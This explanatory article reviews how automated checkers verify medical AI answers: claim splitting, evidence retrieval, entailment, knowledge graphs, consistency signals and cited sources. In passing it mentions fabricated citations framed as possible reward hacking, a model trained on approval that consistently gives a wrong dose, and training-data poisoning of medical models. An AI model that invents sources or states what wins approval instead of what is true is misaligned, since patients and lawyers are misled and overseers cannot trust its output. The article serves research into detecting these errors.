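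VeriScore extracted nothing from 44 of the 300 answers, even though each was an expanded version of a doctor's reply and presumably contained some medical information. On PUMA, a collection of health answers posted by ordinary people on Yahoo, it extracted nothing from 54% of answers, compared with 9% for MedScore. Some of those answers contain nothing to check (one consists of the word "powder"). But VeriScore also skipped an answer that mentions starvation and laxatives as ways to lose weight, then advises against them. MedScore extracted three claims from that answer, including that laxative use "is mentioned as a method for weight loss". This claim is true of many texts and doesn't address whether the method is safe, so a verifier could accept it without checking anything useful.

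An answer without claims has no factuality score, and Huang and colleagues left such answers out of their averages. A product that displayed "no errors found" for such an answer would falsely reassure users.

### One set of answers, scores from 32% to 96%

Huang and colleagues scored the same 300 answers with each splitter and several verifiers. Three verifiers were language models that relied on what they had learned in training: GPT-4o, Mistral Small 3 and OpenBioLLM, a medical model. In a fourth set-up, Mistral Small 3 judged each claim against ten passages from medical literature.

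| Splitter | GPT-4o | Mistral Small 3 | OpenBioLLM | Mistral Small 3 with passages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FActScore | 32.0% | 46.1% | 84.3% | 50.0% |
| MedScore | 76.5% | 78.1% | 95.6% | 70.1% |
| VeriScore | 81.9% | 77.2% | 94.3% | 68.2% |

Replacing FActScore's splitter with MedScore's raised the score by 45 points when GPT-4o was the verifier. Much of the increase comes from the invalid claims. The verifier had instructions to answer "false" if it couldn't verify a claim, so "I spoke to your doctor" counted against the answer as a medical error would. OpenBioLLM accepted most invalid claims, so its scores were high with every splitter. The splitter's prompt also matters a lot. An early version of MedScore, whose prompt had eight examples but no instructions, scored 44% with GPT-4o, compared with 76.5% for the final version.

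None of these figures shows how accurate the answers were, because nobody had labelled the claims as true or false. A higher score doesn't mean the checker is better either, since a verifier that accepted every claim would score 100%. Scores are therefore comparable only if they use the same splitter, splitter prompt, verifier and evidence, and an advertised "95% factual" means very little unless these are reported.

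### Keeping related clauses together

MedScore is designed to fit the necessary context into each small claim. Another approach is to make the claims larger. Song and colleagues had already noticed that checking each part of a sentence separately doesn't always verify the whole sentence. Their example is the claim that Chuck Norris's victory in a 1968 karate championship "solidified" his reputation as one of the world's best martial artists. A source could confirm the victory and the reputation without confirming that one led to the other.

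Iqbal, Ahmad and colleagues (2026), in *MedSNIP*, apply this idea to medicine. Instead of atoms (their word for atomic claims), the verifier judges *snippets*, groups of related clauses whose truth depends on one another. They started with 276 AI answers to medical questions, about half of them short consumer questions and half long exam-style cases. Physicians had already labelled the 5,755 atoms in these answers as true or false. Six annotators with backgrounds in biomedical language processing grouped the atoms into 2,524 snippets, using six patterns:

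| Pattern | Decision | Example |
|---|---|---|
| A. Several properties of one subject | Group | The safe dose of ibuprofen depends on age, weight and overall health. |
| B. Cause or condition | Group | Clozapine is for patients who haven't responded to at least two other antipsychotics. |
| C. Conclusion with its premises | Group | "Option B is the correct answer", together with the sentence that names the treatment. |
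| D. Self-contained fact | Keep separate | A platelet count of 119,000/mm³ is normal. (This is false.) |
| E. Change of topic | Keep separate | The answer moves from a drug's ingredients to the risk of overdose. |
| F. Distinct facts about one subject | Keep separate | One false statement stands among true ones about the same drug. |

One of their examples of pattern B comes from an answer about a blood test for hepatitis A. The test looks for IgM antibodies, which the body makes early in an infection. The answer explains that a non-reactive result doesn't necessarily rule out a past infection, because IgM antibodies may no longer be detectable after a while. Splitting this gives two atoms:

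1. A non-reactive result does not necessarily rule out a past infection.
2. IgM antibodies may not be detectable after a certain period.

The first atom no longer identifies the test. Another hepatitis A test looks for longer-lasting antibodies, and a non-reactive result on that test does suggest that the person has never had the infection. A verifier that found a page about the other test could reject a correct statement. The snippet keeps the result and the reason together, so the verifier can tell which test the answer is about.

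Splitting can also hide an error. Suppose the answer had explained that a non-reactive IgM result doesn't rule out a past infection "because the hepatitis A vaccine gives long-lasting protection". Both claims are true, but the second doesn't explain the first. A verifier that judged them separately would accept both and miss the incorrect "because".

Grouping claims also changes the factuality score. The original ibuprofen answer scored 71% on its seven atomic claims. The six patterns group these claims into four snippets: the drug's three properties, the advice about the stomach, the dose, and the three-day recovery. Two of the four are supported, so the same answer, with the same two errors, scores 50%.

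### Which verifiers benefit from snippets?

Iqbal and colleagues tested six language models as verifiers. Each model saw one atom or snippet at a time, without the rest of the answer, and judged it from its own knowledge. The figures are F1 scores for the false class. In the last two columns, a program made the snippets, either by grouping atoms or directly from the sentences.

| Verifier | Atoms | Human-made snippets | Automatic, from atoms | Automatic, direct |
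|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0.321 | 0.431 | 0.429 | 0.418 |
| GPT-4o | 0.344 | 0.401 | 0.301 | 0.317 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.340 | 0.389 | 0.350 | 0.377 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.344 | 0.401 | 0.330 | 0.366 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.316 | 0.331 | 0.235 | 0.280 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.238 | 0.278 | 0.201 | 0.212 |

Every model did better on human-made snippets than on atoms. With automatic snippets, only GPT-5.4 improved by a statistically significant amount. When the program grouped atoms, four of the other five models did worse than on single atoms, and the drop was significant for Llama 3.3. A longer unit is harder to verify because the verifier has to judge several facts and the relation between them at once.

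Other researchers have found that the best claim size depends on the verifier. *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* (2026) describes a splitter trained to produce claims of the size a particular verifier handles well. According to *CREDENCE* (2026), this kind of training raised fact-checking scores by up to 6.24 points.

Some of the gain from snippets comes from clearer wording. When annotators wrote a snippet, they also replaced pronouns and added missing details, which helps even if the snippet contains only one atom. To separate the effect of wording from that of grouping, Iqbal and colleagues rewrote the atoms in the same way without grouping them. Rewriting alone gave 94% of the gain where the patterns call for separate atoms and 26% where they call for grouping. In the grouping cases, GPT-5.4 scored 0.273 on the raw atoms, 0.306 on the rewritten ones and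 0.399 on the snippets. Iqbal and colleagues attribute the other 74% of that gain to grouping.

Part of that 74% may come from the measure, F1, which tends to rise when false items are more common. Grouping makes them more common because one false atom can make a whole snippet false. Physicians had marked 6.5% of atoms as false in the consumer answers and 10.0% in the exam-style cases, whereas 13.6% of snippets were false. A verifier that catches 60% of false items and wrongly rejects 20% of true ones would have an F1 of 0.31 if 8% of items were false, but 0.42 if 13.6% were. Tests on two other collections avoid this problem because they score the whole text, whichever unit the verifier checks. Grouping atoms raised GPT-5.4's score by 0.026 on one collection and did not raise it on the other. But the texts in those collections had median lengths of 29 and 11 words, compared with 244 in the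 main benchmark, so they contained little to group. Grouping plausibly helps with long answers, especially for causes and conditions, but the size of the benefit is uncertain.

Showing the verifier the question and the full answer along with each item is another way to restore the context that splitting removes. In the largest part of the benchmark, this raised GPT-5.4's F1 on atoms from 0.302 to 0.475, the same as its score on snippets with the same context. GPT-4o did worse on snippets than on atoms in this set-up. With a strong verifier and full context, the main advantage of snippets was their lower cost. Checking all 276 answers cost about $18 with snippets, compared with $27 with atoms.

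Those amounts leave out the cost of making the snippets. In the main test, grouping cut the verifier's workload by 73% and its cost by 54%. But making the snippets with GPT-5.4 cost $23.63, so the whole process cost 19% more than checking atoms. With the small open model GPT-OSS-20B as the splitter, the whole process cost 34% less, but the gain in F1 was smaller.

### True in general, wrong for the patient

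The annotators gave each snippet two labels, one for whether it was correct as a general medical statement and one for whether it was correct for the patient in the question. Their guidelines give the example of a statement that starting clozapine requires a two-week trial, which might be acceptable in general but wrong for a patient who needs a longer one.

The general and patient-specific labels differed for 124 snippets, or 4.9%. Overall, 13.6% of snippets were false in general and 10.5% were false for the specific patient. These rates imply that most of the 124 were false as general statements but acceptable for the patient, and that at most about two dozen were the dangerous kind, sound in general but wrong for the patient. The patient-specific labels are less reliable, with annotator agreement of 0.47 compared with 0.66 for the general ones, where 1 is perfect. The annotators weren't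 chosen for clinical expertise.

Two dozen cases are too few to show how well checkers catch advice that is wrong for a particular person. When an answer leaves out a warning, there is also no snippet to label.

### Leaving the uncertain claims unjudged

Iqbal and colleagues also tried a verifier that searched the web and PubMed, a medical research database, for up to five rounds. It gave each verdict a confidence score from 0 to 1 and could abstain. On the 45 answers held back for the final test, searching barely helped when the verifier judged nearly everything. F1 was 0.497 at 97% coverage, compared with 0.491 for a single judgement without searching. When the researchers counted only verdicts with a confidence of at least 0.90, F1 rose to 0.552, but coverage fell to 61%.

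The higher figure leaves out any false claims among the 39% that the checker didn't judge, so it doesn't mean that the checker found more of the errors in the answers. A person would still have to check those claims. Abstention is useful if someone does check them and the checker clearly labels them as unjudged, not as passed. Two attempts to reach the higher accuracy while judging every claim worked on the development data but not on the final test.

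### When to split and when to group

Small claims work best when a false statement could go unnoticed among true ones. If a verifier judged "ibuprofen relieves pain, lowers fever and is safe at 2,400 mg a day" as one claim, it might accept the whole sentence because most of it is familiar and correct. Even if it rejected the sentence, the user wouldn't know which part was wrong. Checking the three claims separately would show that the dose needs correcting.

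Pattern A carries more risk than the average results suggest. It is the most common pattern, covering 1,008 of the 2,524 snippets, and one wrong item in a list of symptoms or side effects is easy to overlook. In their main results for automatic snippets, Iqbal and colleagues excluded those that mixed true and false atoms (12% or 18% of the total, depending on the method), so these results don't show how often verifiers overlook such errors. Two other scoring rules that kept the mixed snippets gave results in the same direction in eleven of twelve comparisons. This supports the overall ranking but still doesn't show how many such errors the verifiers missed.

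Splitting a sentence loses meaning when a word such as "because", "if", "unless" or "instead" expresses the medical judgement. The annotators' test was whether someone who read only one piece could check whether it was medically correct. A list of side effects can usually be split, because each one can be looked up separately. "Patients must have failed at least one conventional antipsychotic" can't be checked alone, because it doesn't say that this is a condition for taking clozapine.

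Claims within an answer can vary in size. *TriQua* (2026) proposes attaching qualifiers to the core fact in each claim, so that the checker can judge the details individually without losing the context. In the ibuprofen answer, the 2,400 mg limit should be a separate claim that keeps the words "without a prescription". Otherwise the checker could match it with a guide for doctors and accept the claim.

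## How does a checker find evidence and reach a verdict?

After splitting an answer, a checker needs something to compare each claim with. Take the claim that adults who buy ibuprofen without a prescription can take up to 2,400 mg a day. The checker has four main places to look:

| Source | What the checker does | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| The verifier's own knowledge | Asks a language model whether the claim is true | The model may have learned the wrong dose |
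| Web search | Searches for the claim and reads the results | Pages vary in quality, and short previews may not include the dose |
| Medical library, such as PubMed | Fetches the passages most similar to the claim | A similar passage may be about different patients |
| Knowledge graph (a network of medical entities and relations) | Looks for links between ibuprofen and the other things the claim mentions | Simple links tend to leave out limits and conditions |

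A checker could also use the patient's own medical record, which would show that the woman with the sprained knee takes warfarin. *Mitigating Hallucinations in Healthcare LLMs with Granular Fact-Checking and Domain-Specific Adaptation* (Zeba, Al Mamun and colleagues, 2025) describes a checker that compares AI-written hospital summaries with patients' records. The checker applies fixed rules about numbers, dates and negation instead of using a language model, and it reached an F1 of 0.86 on 3,786 statements. But it tests only whether a summary matches the record, not whether advice suits the patient.

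### Does the passage imply the claim?

Once a checker has found a passage, the verifier usually tests for *textual entailment*. A passage entails a claim if anyone who accepted the passage would also have to accept the claim. The test normally has three outcomes. Ji, Kwak and colleagues (2026), in *MedRAGChecker*, define them in their instructions to GPT-4.1, and the dose claim illustrates each one:

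| Outcome | Rule | Invented passage |
|---|---|---|
| Entailment | At least one passage explicitly supports the claim | "Adults can take up to 2,400 mg a day without a prescription." |
| Contradiction | At least one passage explicitly states the opposite | "Without a prescription, do not take more than 1,200 mg a day." |
| Neutral | The passages don't settle the question | "Ibuprofen relieves pain and lowers fever." |

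GPT-4.1 must use only the passages, give a probability for each outcome and quote the words that support its decision. These rules don't cover a search that returns both the first and the second passage, because the claim would then meet the definitions of both entailment and contradiction. If the search returned only the first, a verifier that applied the test perfectly would still accept the wrong dose.

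Developers can prompt a large language model to run this test or train a smaller one to do it. Ji and colleagues had GPT-4.1 label a set of claims, then trained three medical models of seven or eight billion parameters to reproduce its labels. Together, the three small models check a claim for about $0.0004, compared with $0.02 for GPT-4.1. Their combined label matched GPT-4.1's on 87.4% of claims, largely because neutral claims were common and easy to recognise. Their F1 was 95% for neutral claims, 53% for entailment and 41% for contradiction, so they were worst at recognising claims that the evidence contradicts, such as the ibuprofen dose.

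### Searching only when the model is unsure

Searching for evidence on every claim is slow, and a search is hardly necessary for "ibuprofen relieves pain". Wan, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *FaStfact*, let a language model settle the easy claims from its own knowledge. As it extracts each claim, the model labels it supported, non-supported, irrelevant, likely supported, likely non-supported or unsure. The checker skips the search only if the label is one of the first three and the model's confidence in it is above a set threshold:

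C = P(label | claim)

Here C is the probability that the model assigned to the label when writing it. All other claims go to a web search. The first step settled between 58% and 78% of claims on average, depending on which model had written the answers.

On a benchmark of 400 long answers, FaStfact used about 5,600 tokens (the word fragments that language models process) per answer, compared with about 22,800 for VeriScore. Its average score for the answers was 0.780, very close to the human annotators' 0.792. It did worst on biographies, where its average score was 0.677 and the annotators' was 0.522. Only 69% of its labels for biographies agreed with theirs, compared with 85% overall. Biographies also had the most errors, with evidence refuting 24% of their claims, compared with 8% across the benchmark. All these figures may overstate how well FaStfact agrees with human judgment, because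 the annotators started from its claims and labels instead of working independently.

The rule saves money by skipping the search for claims the model is confident about, so the search can't catch a confident mistake. If the model learned 2,400 mg from prescribing guides, it may label the dose "supported" with near certainty. A higher threshold would send more claims to the search, but perhaps not this one. The danger is greatest when the same model wrote the answer, because whatever made it write the wrong dose may also make it accept that dose.

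### Previews and whole web pages

Many checkers that search the web read only the short preview, or search snippet, under each result. (These differ from MedSNIP's snippets, which are groups of clauses.) In Wan and colleagues' tests, previews averaged 24 words and the full pages about 7,000. FaStfact downloads the pages, cuts them into chunks and gives the verifier those whose words best match the claim.

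Wan and colleagues illustrate the difference with the claim that the global smartphone market grew 27% annually from 2010 to 2015. The previews that VeriScore found gave growth figures mostly for other years, so it reported that there was not enough evidence. One of the full pages had a table of yearly sales, which rose from 297 million phones in 2010 to 1,424 million in 2015. FaStfact's verifier calculated the growth for each year, got figures between 14% and 59%, and rejected the claim because growth had not been a steady 27%. This reasoning is weak, since "27% annually" could easily mean an average, but the verdict was correct because the average was about 37%.

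### What a medical library returns

A medical library excludes much of the web's unreliable material, but the checker still has to find the right passage in the library. Kim, Sohn and colleagues (2025) tested this kind of search in *Rethinking Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Medicine*, using 100 patients' questions, 100 exam-style cases and a list of 1,924 facts that good answers would have to include. For each question or case, a search program fetched 16 passages from a mixed medical collection, and 18 medical experts judged whether each passage contained any of the necessary facts.

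| | Patients' questions | Exam-style cases | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passages that were relevant | 28.1% | 15.5% | 21.8% |
| Questions with no relevant passage | 25% | 37% | 31% |
| Necessary facts found in at least one passage | 53.6% | 27.8% | 40.7% |

The search program ranks passages by their similarity to the question, and a passage can be similar without containing the answer. When asked whether poison ivy is contagious, it returned passages about the comic-book character Poison Ivy. In another case, GPT-4o wrote that 400 mg was the safest single dose of ibuprofen and cited a study in which people took 400 mg. The study measured how the body processes the drug and did not address which dose was safe.

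Kim and colleagues studied systems that search before they write an answer, not checkers. A checker's search is easier in one way, because a claim names the fact to look for, while a patient's question may list symptoms without naming the disease. But a wrong claim can misdirect the search. In one of Kim and colleagues' tests, a model reasoned about a sick child before searching and guessed parvovirus. It then searched based on that guess and found no evidence for the correct diagnosis, ehrlichiosis, a tick-borne infection. A checker that searched for "the child has a parvovirus infection" might well find the same unhelpful passages.

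Irrelevant passages can make answers less accurate than no search at all. With the search, the share of GPT-4o's answers that counted as factual fell from 68% to 62%. The newer GPT-5.4 lost 5 percentage points of accuracy on a set of published clinical cases. Kim and colleagues then rewrote the search queries and trained a filter to remove irrelevant passages, which recovered all but one point of GPT-5.4's loss. They suggest that strong models have already learned much of what common medical collections contain, so the passages add little and can still mislead. This fits the small benefit that Iqbal and colleagues saw when they gave their verifier a search tool. Searching should help more with recent guidelines or a hospital's own rules, which a model can't have learned in training, but standard tests rarely cover these.

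### Following links in a knowledge graph

In a knowledge graph, each node is an entity, such as a drug, disease or symptom, and each link is a relation, such as "treats" or "causes". Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing Automated Fact-Checking for Medical LLM Responses with Knowledge Graphs*, built a checker called FAITH that uses such a graph instead of passages of text. It works in four steps:

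1. GPT-4o turns the answer into claims with a subject, a relation and an object, such as "ibuprofen – treats – pain".
2. The checker matches the subject and object to nodes in the Unified Medical Language System (UMLS), which combines over 200 medical vocabularies and contains 3.4 million concepts. Synonyms and spelling variants share a code, so "haemoptysis" and "hemoptysis" (coughing up blood) lead to the same node.
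3. It finds the shortest path of links between the two nodes.
4. It scores the path, then averages the scores of all the claims to get a score for the answer.

For a path through nodes n₁ to nₖ, joined by relations r₁ to rₖ₋₁, the score of a claim with relation r is:

score = S ÷ [ Σ exp(100 × PR(nᵢ)) ÷ u(rᵢ₋₁, r) + 1 ÷ u(rₖ₋₁, r) ]

The sum runs over the nodes between the two ends of the path. S is the average similarity in meaning between the relations on the path and the relation in the claim. PR is PageRank, which measures how central a node is in the graph and is high for general concepts such as "disease". The quantity u is higher for relations that tend to occur together in the graph.

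If S is 0.9 and every u is 1, a single link between ibuprofen and pain scores 0.9 ÷ 1 = 0.9, because the sum is empty. If the path goes through one very specific node, whose exponential term is close to 1, the score drops to about 0.9 ÷ 2 = 0.45. If it goes through a general node with a term of 3, the score is 0.9 ÷ 4, or about 0.23. Short paths through specific concepts therefore score higher. Almost any two medical terms are connected through a concept as broad as "disease", so such a path is weak evidence.

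To test FAITH, Zhou and colleagues asked 20 UK clinicians to rate answers to 16 medical exam questions. The answers came from GPT-4o, Llama 3.1 and the official answer key, and at least two clinicians rated each one. FAITH's scores had a correlation of 0.696 with the clinicians' ratings, the highest of the automatic measures compared. The correlation was 0.081 for BLEU, an older measure that counts words shared with a reference answer.

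A correlation of 0.696 means FAITH's scores account for a little under half of the variation in the ratings. Some of the correlation may reflect differences between the three sources, because the clinicians rated the official answers highest and Llama's lowest. The correlation is also for whole answers, and FAITH was less reliable at finding the specific claim that was wrong. When clinicians marked the most incorrect claim in an answer, FAITH identified it with a precision of 0.65 and a recall of 0.59. The marked claim was among FAITH's five lowest-scoring claims 84% of the time, which is less impressive if the answer contained only six or seven claims.

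FAITH abstains when it can't match a claim's entities to the graph, labeling the claim "unverifiable" and leaving it out of the score. An answer's score may therefore cover only the claims that are easy to match. "Ibuprofen relieves pain" fits the graph well, but the claim about the dose depends on an amount, a time period and the words "without a prescription", and a path between two nodes is unlikely to capture all three. The graph can also link a drug to a disease either because the drug treats it or because patients with that disease must avoid the drug. FAITH relies on the similarity measure S to distinguish these links, but such measures often rate opposites as similar because opposites appear in similar sentences.

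### Combining passages with a graph

MedRAGChecker uses a graph to double-check claims that the text verifier accepts. Ji and colleagues' main example is the false claim that aspirin is safe for children with viral infections. In these children, aspirin can cause Reye's syndrome, a rare but dangerous illness that affects the brain and liver. The passages that the search returned didn't mention Reye's syndrome. The text verifier gave a 0.93 probability that the passages supported the claim, but the graph gave the claim a plausibility score of only 0.05.

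The checker combines the two numbers only if the text probability p is above 0.7 and the graph score s is below 0.3. Otherwise, it uses the text probability alone. The combined score P is:

logit(P) = β × logit(p) + (1 − β) × logit(s), where logit(x) = ln(x ÷ (1 − x))

The logit turns a probability into a number of any size, positive or negative, and β sets how much the text counts. In the aspirin example, P is 0.18 and the checker rejects the claim. These figures imply a β of about 0.26, so the graph counted for almost three times as much as the text.

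This rule can only lower a claim's score, so it can catch an error that the text verifier missed, but it can't correct the verifier's rejection of a true claim. It applied to 12.3% of the claims that the checker could link to the graph.

A claim can get a low graph score without conflicting with medical knowledge, because the graph may lack the relevant link. Ji and colleagues compared a small graph, which covered 63% of the pairs of entities in their claims, with a larger one that covered 94%. They conclude that the small graph produced false contradictions, but their results are mixed. Adding the small graph raised the share of claims marked as contradicted from 14.6% to 27.3% for one model's answers, but lowered it from 20.7% to 10.4% for another's. The two graphs also used different scoring methods, so coverage may not explain the whole difference.

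The graph was most useful for claims about drugs. When it changed the verdict, it corrected a mistake in 72% of claims about side effects and 68% of claims about treatments. For general lifestyle advice, it made the verdict worse in 23% of cases. Ji and colleagues also report that, where the combined and text-only verdicts differed, human annotators agreed with the combined verdict 69.8% of the time and with the text-only verdict 63.4% of the time. These figures can't both describe that set of claims, because they add up to 133% and nobody can agree with two opposite verdicts on one claim. If they come from a wider set, they suggest a modest improvement.

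### Searching in several rounds

The methods so far look for evidence once, or not at all. Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues (2026), in *DeepFact*, built a more persistent checker, DeepFact-Eval, for the long reports that AI research tools write from many sources. It judges one sentence at a time in a loop:

1. It reads the whole report to work out what the sentence means in context.
2. It writes several different search queries to cover the subject broadly.
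3. It retrieves documents through Google and has a language model summarise each one.
4. It asks follow-up questions about each document, to find details that the summary left out.
5. If the evidence is still too thin and the budget allows, it returns to step 2. Otherwise, it gives a verdict with reasons.

For the ibuprofen dose, the broad search might find both a leaflet and a prescribing guide. A summary of the guide could easily include only "maximum dose 2,400 mg a day". A follow-up question such as "Does this limit apply to people without a prescription?" would send the checker back to the guide, where it could find that the limit applies only under a doctor's supervision.

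Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues compared DeepFact-Eval with other checkers on 621 sentences from reports on subjects such as public health, education and environmental engineering. A sentence counted as unsupported if any part of it was contradicted or unproven. All the checkers used GPT-4.1 except in the last row. The first four checkers relied on search previews. The figures for unsupported sentences are estimates from the published accuracy, precision and recall, rounded to the nearest 5%.

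| Checker | Accuracy | Supported sentences accepted | Unsupported sentences rejected | Cost per sentence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VeriScore | 52.5% | 37% | about 75% | negligible |
| FactCheck-GPT | 55.0% | 51% | about 60% | negligible |
| SAFE | 55.9% | 41% | about 80% | negligible |
| FIRE | 58.5% | 58% | about 60% | negligible |
| GPT-Researcher | 69.1% | 99% | about 20% | $0.18 |
| DeepFact-Eval, ten sentences at a time | 76.3% | 89% | about 55% | $0.21 |
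| DeepFact-Eval | 83.4% | 88% | about 75% | $1.16 |
| DeepFact-Eval with GPT-5 | 87.2% | 92% | about 80% | not reported |

Roughly 60% of the sentences were supported, so a program that accepted everything would have been at least as accurate as any of the four preview-based checkers. These checkers tend to treat a claim as unsupported when the preview doesn't contain the evidence. SAFE rejected about as many unsupported sentences as the best version of DeepFact-Eval, but it also rejected 59% of the supported ones. GPT-Researcher, a general research tool that the team adapted for checking, made the opposite error, accepting sentences when a source was merely on the same topic. DeepFact-Eval's main advantage over VeriScore and SAFE was that it rejected far fewer supported sentences.

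The comparison may favour DeepFact-Eval, because the experts who set the reference labels revised them after seeing its verdicts. The preview-based checkers were also at a disadvantage because they were designed for simpler claims than these long technical sentences. DeepFact-Eval also did well on SciFact, an older collection of scientific claims, where its verdicts matched 84.6% of the existing labels.

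MedScore extracted about 12 claims from a typical medical answer. DeepFact-Eval costs $1.16 per claim, so checking all 12 would cost about $14. Checking ten related sentences together reduces the cost to about $2.50 per answer, but by the estimates above, the share of unsupported sentences that it misses rises from about a quarter to nearly half. A hospital could reasonably pay $14 to check a leaflet that thousands of patients will read, but $14 per answer is too expensive for a free chatbot that answers millions of questions a day.

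Reading whole documents doesn't remove every error. DeepFact-Eval accepted a sentence stating that researchers had trained a special reward model for long texts, because another team's paper described their work that way. The researchers had actually used existing language models as judges. DeepFact-Eval could have found the paper's mistake only by reading the original work.

### When the evidence misleads

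A passage can be accurate and still be the wrong evidence for a claim. For example, a verifier could take the true statement "aspirin reduces fever" as support for giving aspirin to a feverish child. Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues list this overreach among the common faults of AI-written reports, which extend findings to other groups or drop conditions such as "in low-resource settings". A verifier built on the same kind of language model can make the same mistake when it reads a passage. Even when the claim specifies the patients, the verifier has to check that the passage is about similar ones.

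Old guidance causes a different problem because it may once have been correct. Doctors used to recommend a daily low-dose aspirin to many healthy older people to prevent a first heart attack. US guidance now advises people aged 60 or over not to start taking it for this purpose. If a chatbot gave the 68-year-old woman the old advice, a checker could find plenty of respectable articles that support it. Limiting the search to recent documents would help, but a small new trial shouldn't outweigh an established guideline.

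Some checkers therefore look for disagreement between sources. Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues count a sentence as supported only if no equally credible source contradicts any part of it. FaStfact gives claims with conflicting evidence a separate label, but counts them as non-supported in its final score. Both approaches can work only if the search finds the newer guidance as well as the old.

The open web also contains pages that are wrong. The page that helped FaStfact reject the smartphone claim supplied eight of the ten chunks of evidence, but one of those chunks gives smartphone shipments in 2023 as 43 billion, about 32 times the figure in the page's own sales table. A verifier that received only this chunk would have had good reason to mark a claim of 43 billion as supported. Counting sources is a poor safeguard because websites copy from one another, so ten pages may repeat one mistake.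 A chatbot's error can even become evidence for itself if someone publishes the answer online and a checker later finds it.

A checker can avoid many bad pages by searching only a list of trusted sites or a medical library, but it may then miss recent or unusual facts. Wan and colleagues note that useful evidence may also be behind a paywall. Knowledge graphs are harder to contaminate than the web, but they contain errors too. When Zhou and colleagues added random false links amounting to 20% of their graph, FAITH's performance fell. A verifier that relies on its own knowledge can also be contaminated. Alber and colleagues (2025), cited by Zhou and colleagues, found that medical language models are vulnerable to false text planted in their training data.

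### Checking without outside evidence

Some methods avoid these problems by using no outside evidence. They look for signs that the model itself is unsure. One such sign is *semantic entropy*, which Farquhar and colleagues described in *Nature* in 2024. The checker asks the model the same question several times, groups the answers by meaning and measures how widely they are spread:

H = −Σ pₘ ln pₘ

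Here pₘ is the share of answers with meaning m. Suppose a model answers a question about the maximum dose of ibuprofen ten times, and gives 1,200 mg five times, 2,400 mg three times and 3,200 mg twice. The entropy is about 1.03, which suggests the model may be guessing. If it answers 2,400 mg all ten times, the entropy is zero, whether or not that answer is correct.

Semantic entropy is therefore good at finding details that a model makes up differently each time, but it misses errors that the model makes consistently. Comparing several models helps if they make different mistakes. Zeba and colleagues describe one such method, Finch-Zk, which improved the F1 for detecting errors by 6% to 39%. They point out that such methods can find inconsistencies but can't guarantee that an answer agrees with clinical facts. Models trained on much the same text may also share misconceptions.

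A *probe* is a small program that instead uses the model's internal activity as it processes a statement to predict whether the statement is true. Researchers train it on statements they already know to be true or false. If the model has wrongly learned that the limit is 2,400 mg, its internal activity may look much the same as it does for a true statement, and the probe will probably miss the error.

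If training on human approval has taught a model to give the wrong dose every time, asking the same question repeatedly will no longer reveal any uncertainty. A probe might still detect the error if the model has kept some internal trace of the correct dose and only learned to write the wrong one.

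## How are cited sources checked in medicine and law?

Many chatbots now attach citations to their answers, so a checker can open the cited source instead of searching for its own evidence. Suppose the ibuprofen answer cited a prescribing guide for the 2,400 mg dose. The guide might not exist, it might give a different figure, or it might give 2,400 mg only for patients under a doctor's supervision. In *When fluency outpaces provenance*, Peng and Feng (2026) ask whether a cited health source exists, whether it supports the specific claim, and whether it is adequate for the reader's situation. Lawyers have to ask the same questions about a cited case.

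| Question | In medicine | In law | Lookup or judgment? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does it exist? | Is there an article with this title, author and journal? | Is there a case with this name and reference? | Mostly lookup |
| Does it support the claim? | Does the article give this dose for these patients? | Did the court decide this? | A text search can find exact quotations, but the rest needs judgment |
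| Is it good authority? | Is the guideline current? | Has a later court overruled the case? | Lookup finds cases and papers that someone has flagged, but the rest needs judgment |

Peng and Feng suggest that readers may stop checking an answer simply because it has citations. They haven't tested this, but if they are right, citations are another quick sign that raters can rely on, along with confidence and detail.

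### Does the source exist?

Early studies of medical citations looked mainly for invented references. Aljamaan and Malki (2024) proposed a Reference Hallucination Score, which combines errors in six bibliographic items with a check that the reference matches the prompt's keywords. They gave six chatbots ten medical prompts and asked for ten references for each. ChatGPT 3.5 and Bing had the worst score, 11, while the research tools Elicit and SciSpace scored 1. The score is now mainly of historical interest because the chatbots are old and a paper can match the words "ibuprofen" and "dose" without supporting a claim about the dose.

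Newer models still get references wrong. *Multidimensional evaluation of large language models on the AAP in-service examination* reports that in one GPT-5 set-up, about 62% of citations to journal articles passed every check, compared with 36% of citations to books. Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026) tested legal citations in *Who Checks the Citations?* by giving eight versions of ChatGPT the same 92 requests for legal documents. They counted a citation as invented if it matched no real case or if its name and reference belonged to different cases. The rate of invented citations fell from around 25% for early models to 1.23% for a mid-2024 version of GPT-4o, but was 6.57% for GPT-5.1.

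A failed lookup doesn't prove that a source is invented, because no database is complete. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) compared an automatic lookup with labels from people who hadn't seen its results. The two agreed on only 46% of a hand-checked sample, partly because the lookup couldn't distinguish invented works from real ones missing from its databases. The study therefore used a language model with web search to re-examine the 31,980 citations that the lookup had rejected or couldn't verify. The study counted a real work with the wrong year as real, but a real title with another work's authors as fabricated.

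Looking up sources also helps only if someone does it. In July 2025, Henry Wingate, a federal judge in Mississippi, temporarily blocked a state law that restricts diversity programs in public schools and colleges. Robinson (2026) reports in *5th Circuit reassigns Mississippi DEI case after judge's orders cite fabricated parties* that the order named 11 plaintiffs who had never been parties to the case, attributed to the law four phrases that are not in its text, and cited declarations from four people who, according to the appeals court, "may not even exist". The state's lawyers pointed out errors two days later, and Wingate's court replaced the order, but the corrected version still cited an appeals court case that doesn't exist.

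Wingate said that a law clerk had used the AI tool Perplexity on an early draft, which was put on the public record by mistake without the usual review. In October 2026 the Fifth Circuit, the appeals court for the region, threw out Wingate's later injunction against the law and reassigned the case to another judge. Law360's *'Grave Errors'* quotes the court's description of "falsehoods and fabrications". A database search would have exposed the missing case, and a text search of the law the four phrases. The Fifth Circuit also found that Wingate had misread Supreme Court decisions, which no lookup would have revealed.

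### Does the source support the claim?

SourceCheckup is a program that tests whether the sources in a medical answer support what the answer says. Its developers, Kevin Wu, Eric Wu, Daniel Ho and James Zou, describe it in Stanford HAI's *Generating Medical Errors* (2024). It works as follows:

1. It generates medical questions from three kinds of material: Mayo Clinic pages for patients, UpToDate articles for doctors, and posts on Reddit's AskDocs forum.
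2. It collects a chatbot's answer to each question, with the sources.
3. It tests whether each web address leads to a real page.
4. It splits the answer into statements, and GPT-4 compares each one with the sources. A statement counts as supported if at least one source in the same answer backs it.

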